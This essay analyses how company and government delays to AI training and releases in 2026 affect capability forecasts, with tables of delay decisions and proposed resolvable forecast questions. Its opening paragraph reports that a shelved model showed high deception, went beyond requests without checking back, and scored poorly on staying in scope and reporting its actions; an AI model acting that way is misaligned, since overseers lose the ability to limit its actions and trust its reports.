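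Three days later, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, explained the decision on the record. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the original request without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within its authorised scope and one of reporting what it had done.

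In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) agreed with the decision but argued that a private company should not be the one to make it. A government regulator might be better for the public, but its decisions would not be much easier to predict unless it published its criteria.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies had to slow capability gains so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In a second essay on 30 November, he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The main reasons, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), were to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and no incident had prompted the delay.

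The essay announced several other measures, which are easy to confuse. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. It had limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while testing it further. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), it had also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to projects such as alignment. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) described the six weeks as a delay to a model's release. A reader who relied on that article would have changed the wrong forecast, since a model whose pretraining starts in January can't have been close to release in November.

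The AI researcher annawang suggests sorting delays by whether they block external deployment, internal deployment or further training. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, was writing about proposed rules, but the same categories work for the decisions of 2026:

| Decision | Who made or requested it | What it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos limited to about 50 organisations (April) | Anthropic | Public access and outside testing |
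| No expansion to 120 organisations (April) | White House | Partners' access |
| GPT-5.6 to trusted partners first (June) | White House | Public access |
| Training pauses (July and September) | OpenAI | Training |
| GPT-6.1 Astra shelved (September) | OpenAI | Public access |
| General releases paused (November) | Anthropic | Public access |
| Limits on staff use of a frontier model (November) | Anthropic | Internal use, and so research |
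| Pretraining delayed to January (November) | Anthropic | Training |

In this list, only the companies held back training, while the government's requests concerned finished models. Through November, a forecaster predicting what a US company could train therefore had more reason to watch the company's own safety tests than the White House. Congress was considering new laws that could change this.

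The categories affect each other. A company that can't sell a model loses revenue that could have paid for the next one. But serving customers uses chips, which can be scarce, as the White House's worry about Mythos shows. A company that keeps a model private could use some of those chips for research, so a limit on release might slightly speed up training.

### Why six weeks of delay may cost three days

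Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the group's model of AI research to simulate delaying one pretraining run by six weeks while all other research continued. Lifland thinks the resulting estimate is a little too low.

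Most of the model's progress comes from work that continues during the delay, as researchers run experiments, improve algorithms and use the AI systems they already have. When the big run starts, it benefits from what they learned in the meantime. A loss of 2.5 days is equivalent to research running about 6% slower than normal for six weeks. If progress depended entirely on the delayed run, the loss would be closer to the full 42 days.

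Someone predicting when Anthropic will release its next generation of models should move the date by up to six weeks to account for the delay. The delay should hardly change a prediction of when AI will first be able to do something dangerous, especially if another company might develop that ability first.

Lifland's precise figure is open to doubt, partly because the same model had given less than a 4% chance to the acceleration that METR reported in November. Estimating a delay means comparing two simulations from one model, so many errors affect both and cancel out, but an error about the importance of pretraining would not. OpenAI's base models had been improving much faster since February. If better pretraining is now driving progress, postponing a pretraining run would delay progress by more than Lifland estimated. His estimate also covers only the pretraining delay, and moving 100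 people off capabilities research would slow progress further.

Amodei also promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each frontier model before using it for capabilities research, as an experiment, and recommended a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. These waits work differently because they slow the feedback loop in which AI helps to build better AI. Lifland and Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, both used the AI Futures Project's modelling to estimate their effect, though for different milestones:

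| Measure | Full automation of AI research | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60-day wait | About 2 months later (60 to 90 days) | About 3.5 to 5 months later (60 to 90 days) | 126 days later |

The waits apply to every new model, whereas Anthropic's pretraining delay affects one run. During each wait, researchers have to use a slightly older model, so the next model takes longer to build and then has its own wait. A 14-day rule can therefore cause a 37-day delay. But because the older model is only slightly worse, even a 60-day rule adds much less than the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped pacing might provide. The two analyses share a model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland's figures also assume that the rule lasts throughout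 the takeoff.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considered the promise nearly worthless because 14 days is so short. It may be nearly worthless as a safety measure, but a month's difference would still be enough to decide some forecasts with fixed deadlines.

### How a growing delay looks like slower progress

Forecasters usually plot capabilities against release dates. Suppose a company finishes a better model every three months, and the models' time horizons double every four months. The table compares a constant delay before release with one that grows by a month with each model.

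| Model finished | Time horizon | Release with a constant delay | Release with a growing delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 2 hours | Month 3 | Month 1 |
| Month 3 | 3.4 hours | Month 6 | Month 5 |
| Month 6 | 5.7 hours | Month 9 | Month 9 |
| Month 9 | 9.5 hours | Month 12 | Month 13 |
| Month 12 | 16 hours | Month 15 | Month 17 |

With the constant delay, the public sees three doublings in 12 months, which gives the true doubling time of four months. The line moves three months to the right, but its slope doesn't change. With the growing delay, the same three doublings take 16 months to become public, so the doubling time appears to be about 5.3 months.

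By month 17 the company would have finished a model with a horizon of 27 hours, while the best public model had a horizon of 16 hours. An outsider who saw only public models could easily conclude, wrongly, that research had slowed down.

Delays can't keep growing like this, because a company would eventually skip the old model and release a newer one. When delays shrink, progress looks faster than it is. If companies release four months of progress in three months, a doubling time of four months looks like three. The public trend could therefore swing from a doubling time of 5.3 months to 3 and back without any change in the research. That range is large enough to matter in the arguments over METR's chart.

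Even a constant delay can mislead forecasters when it is first introduced. If every company suddenly adds a month of government review, the first year of releases contains only 11 months of progress, and a four-month doubling time appears to be 4.4 months. After that, the trend returns to its normal slope. A forecaster who fits a line through data from before and after the change could mistake a one-time delay for a lasting slowdown.

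OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra and next released GPT-6.2 Astra, so a chart of public models has a longer gap and perhaps a bigger jump. If more capable models are also more likely to fail safety tests, the released models will be weaker on average than all the models companies have built, and progress will look slower even if the models that pass are released on time.

The best correction is to plot each model by the date when staff first used it, as METR did with Anthropic's internal data. Companies publish some of these dates, including the one for Mythos, but too few for outsiders to redraw the whole chart. Without the rest, an apparent slowdown in releases should lower forecasts for publicly available models but leave forecasts for internal models mostly unchanged until test results or company statements show that research has also slowed.

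### Can anyone still forecast a release?

There is a good case against making confident forecasts about release dates now. Forecasters normally start from how often something has happened before, but the US government had never asked a company to restrict a launch in advance until June 2026. The rules they might use instead are secret. Policy also changes quickly and inconsistently. In April, the White House opposed wider access to Mythos while preparing a way for more federal agencies to use it. In June it asked OpenAI to slow a release, and in September the president rejected slowing down. A few officials make these decisions, often in response to unexpected incidents, so extrapolating a trend from them makes little sense.

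This argument is convincing for exact dates a few months away, but it matters less for forecasts of how capable public models will be. If time horizons double every four months, a three-month error in a release date changes the expected horizon by a factor of 1.7, while METR's choice of tasks alone can change its estimates by a factor of two in either direction. Someone forecasting whether the public will have access to agents with week-long time horizons by 2029 can allow for an unexpected delay with a slightly wider interval.

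The other reply is that forecasters can make their forecasts conditional or forecast internal models instead. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, predicts that AI will outperform top experts in February 2029 "absent any pacing". If AI's judgement about which results will matter in practice improves as fast as the AI Futures Project assumes, the same model gives June 2027. Both dates leave policy out, so the 20-month difference comes entirely from a disagreement about research. If only one date had included a guess about Congress, readers couldn't tell how much of the difference came from that disagreement.

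The condition "absent any pacing" is weak because it may already be false. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses "pacing" to mean controlling when companies develop AI above a given level. That excludes a limit on release alone but could include Anthropic's six-week delay. If the predicted AI did not arrive by the forecast date, the forecaster could cite that delay and say the forecast never applied. A stricter condition would prevent this, such as "unless deliberate action stops frontier training at the leading company for more than three months in total".

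Outsiders may not be able to score forecasts about internal models. METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic shows how little of the evidence may become public. These forecasts work best when the company or an evaluator is likely to publish the answer, even a year late.

A forecaster can also predict policy and capabilities separately, then combine the forecasts. Macroscopic Ventures paid forecasters at the Swift Centre to estimate how long deliberate pacing would delay AI that outperforms top experts. Oscar reports in *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI* that they gave a 19% chance of a delay of a year or more. Combining their probabilities with the AI Futures Project's dates made the median date seven to nine months later.

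A fairly unlikely delay can move the median by several months. Suppose a forecast without pacing gives a 50% chance of arrival by some date and another 1.5 percentage points each month after that. If pacing delays a fifth of the possible arrivals by more than a year, the chance by the original date falls to 40% and then rises by only 1.2 points a month. The forecast then reaches 50% a little over eight months after the original date.

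Oscar's calculation assumes that pacing is equally likely whether AI progress is fast or slow. Fast progress might frighten governments into acting, which would move the median further, or it might leave them no time to act, which would move it less. Nobody has good evidence about which effect is stronger, and a single combined number hides this uncertainty.

Separate forecasts are easier to learn from too. Suppose a forecaster in August had given a 90% chance that OpenAI would finish a successor to GPT-6 Astra by the end of September, and an 80% chance that, if it did, it would release the model by the end of October. Together these imply a 72% chance of a release. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the combined forecast would have had a poor Brier score of 0.52. The two parts would have scored 0.01 and 0.64, showing that the forecaster had predicted OpenAI's research well and its release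 decision badly.

### Questions that someone can settle

The answer to "When will the next Claude model come out?" depends on the start of training, safety testing, government review and company strategy. The questions below cover these separately, and each has a deadline and a source that could settle it.

| What the forecaster wants to know | A better question |
|---|---|
| How good the next public Claude model will be | If Anthropic makes a model newer than Claude Fable 5.2 generally available by 30 June 2027, what will its first published score on Epoch's public index be? |
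| How good internal models are | What will be the longest 80% time horizon that METR publishes by the end of 2027 for any model, released or not, that existed on 30 June 2027? |
| Whether Anthropic's training delay has ended | Will Anthropic have said publicly by 28 February 2027 that it has begun pretraining its next frontier model? |
| Whether the government's rules are becoming clearer | Will the White House publish the full testing framework by 31 March 2027? |
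| Whether release delays are growing | Among the frontier models that Anthropic and OpenAI release in 2027, what will be the median time from first internal use to general availability, for models with both dates published? |

The first question is void if Anthropic releases nothing in time. It also needs a separate forecast for each possible release quarter, because a model released in June will probably be better than one released in January. Otherwise someone could get the score right by underestimating the pace of research and expecting the release later than it comes, since the two errors would offset each other.

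The answer to the question about pretraining depends on what Anthropic announces. If the company started on time but said nothing, the answer would be no. A forecaster who wants to know whether training started on time would need to estimate the probability of an unannounced start separately. Anthropic could show whether it did by publishing the start date once the model is out.
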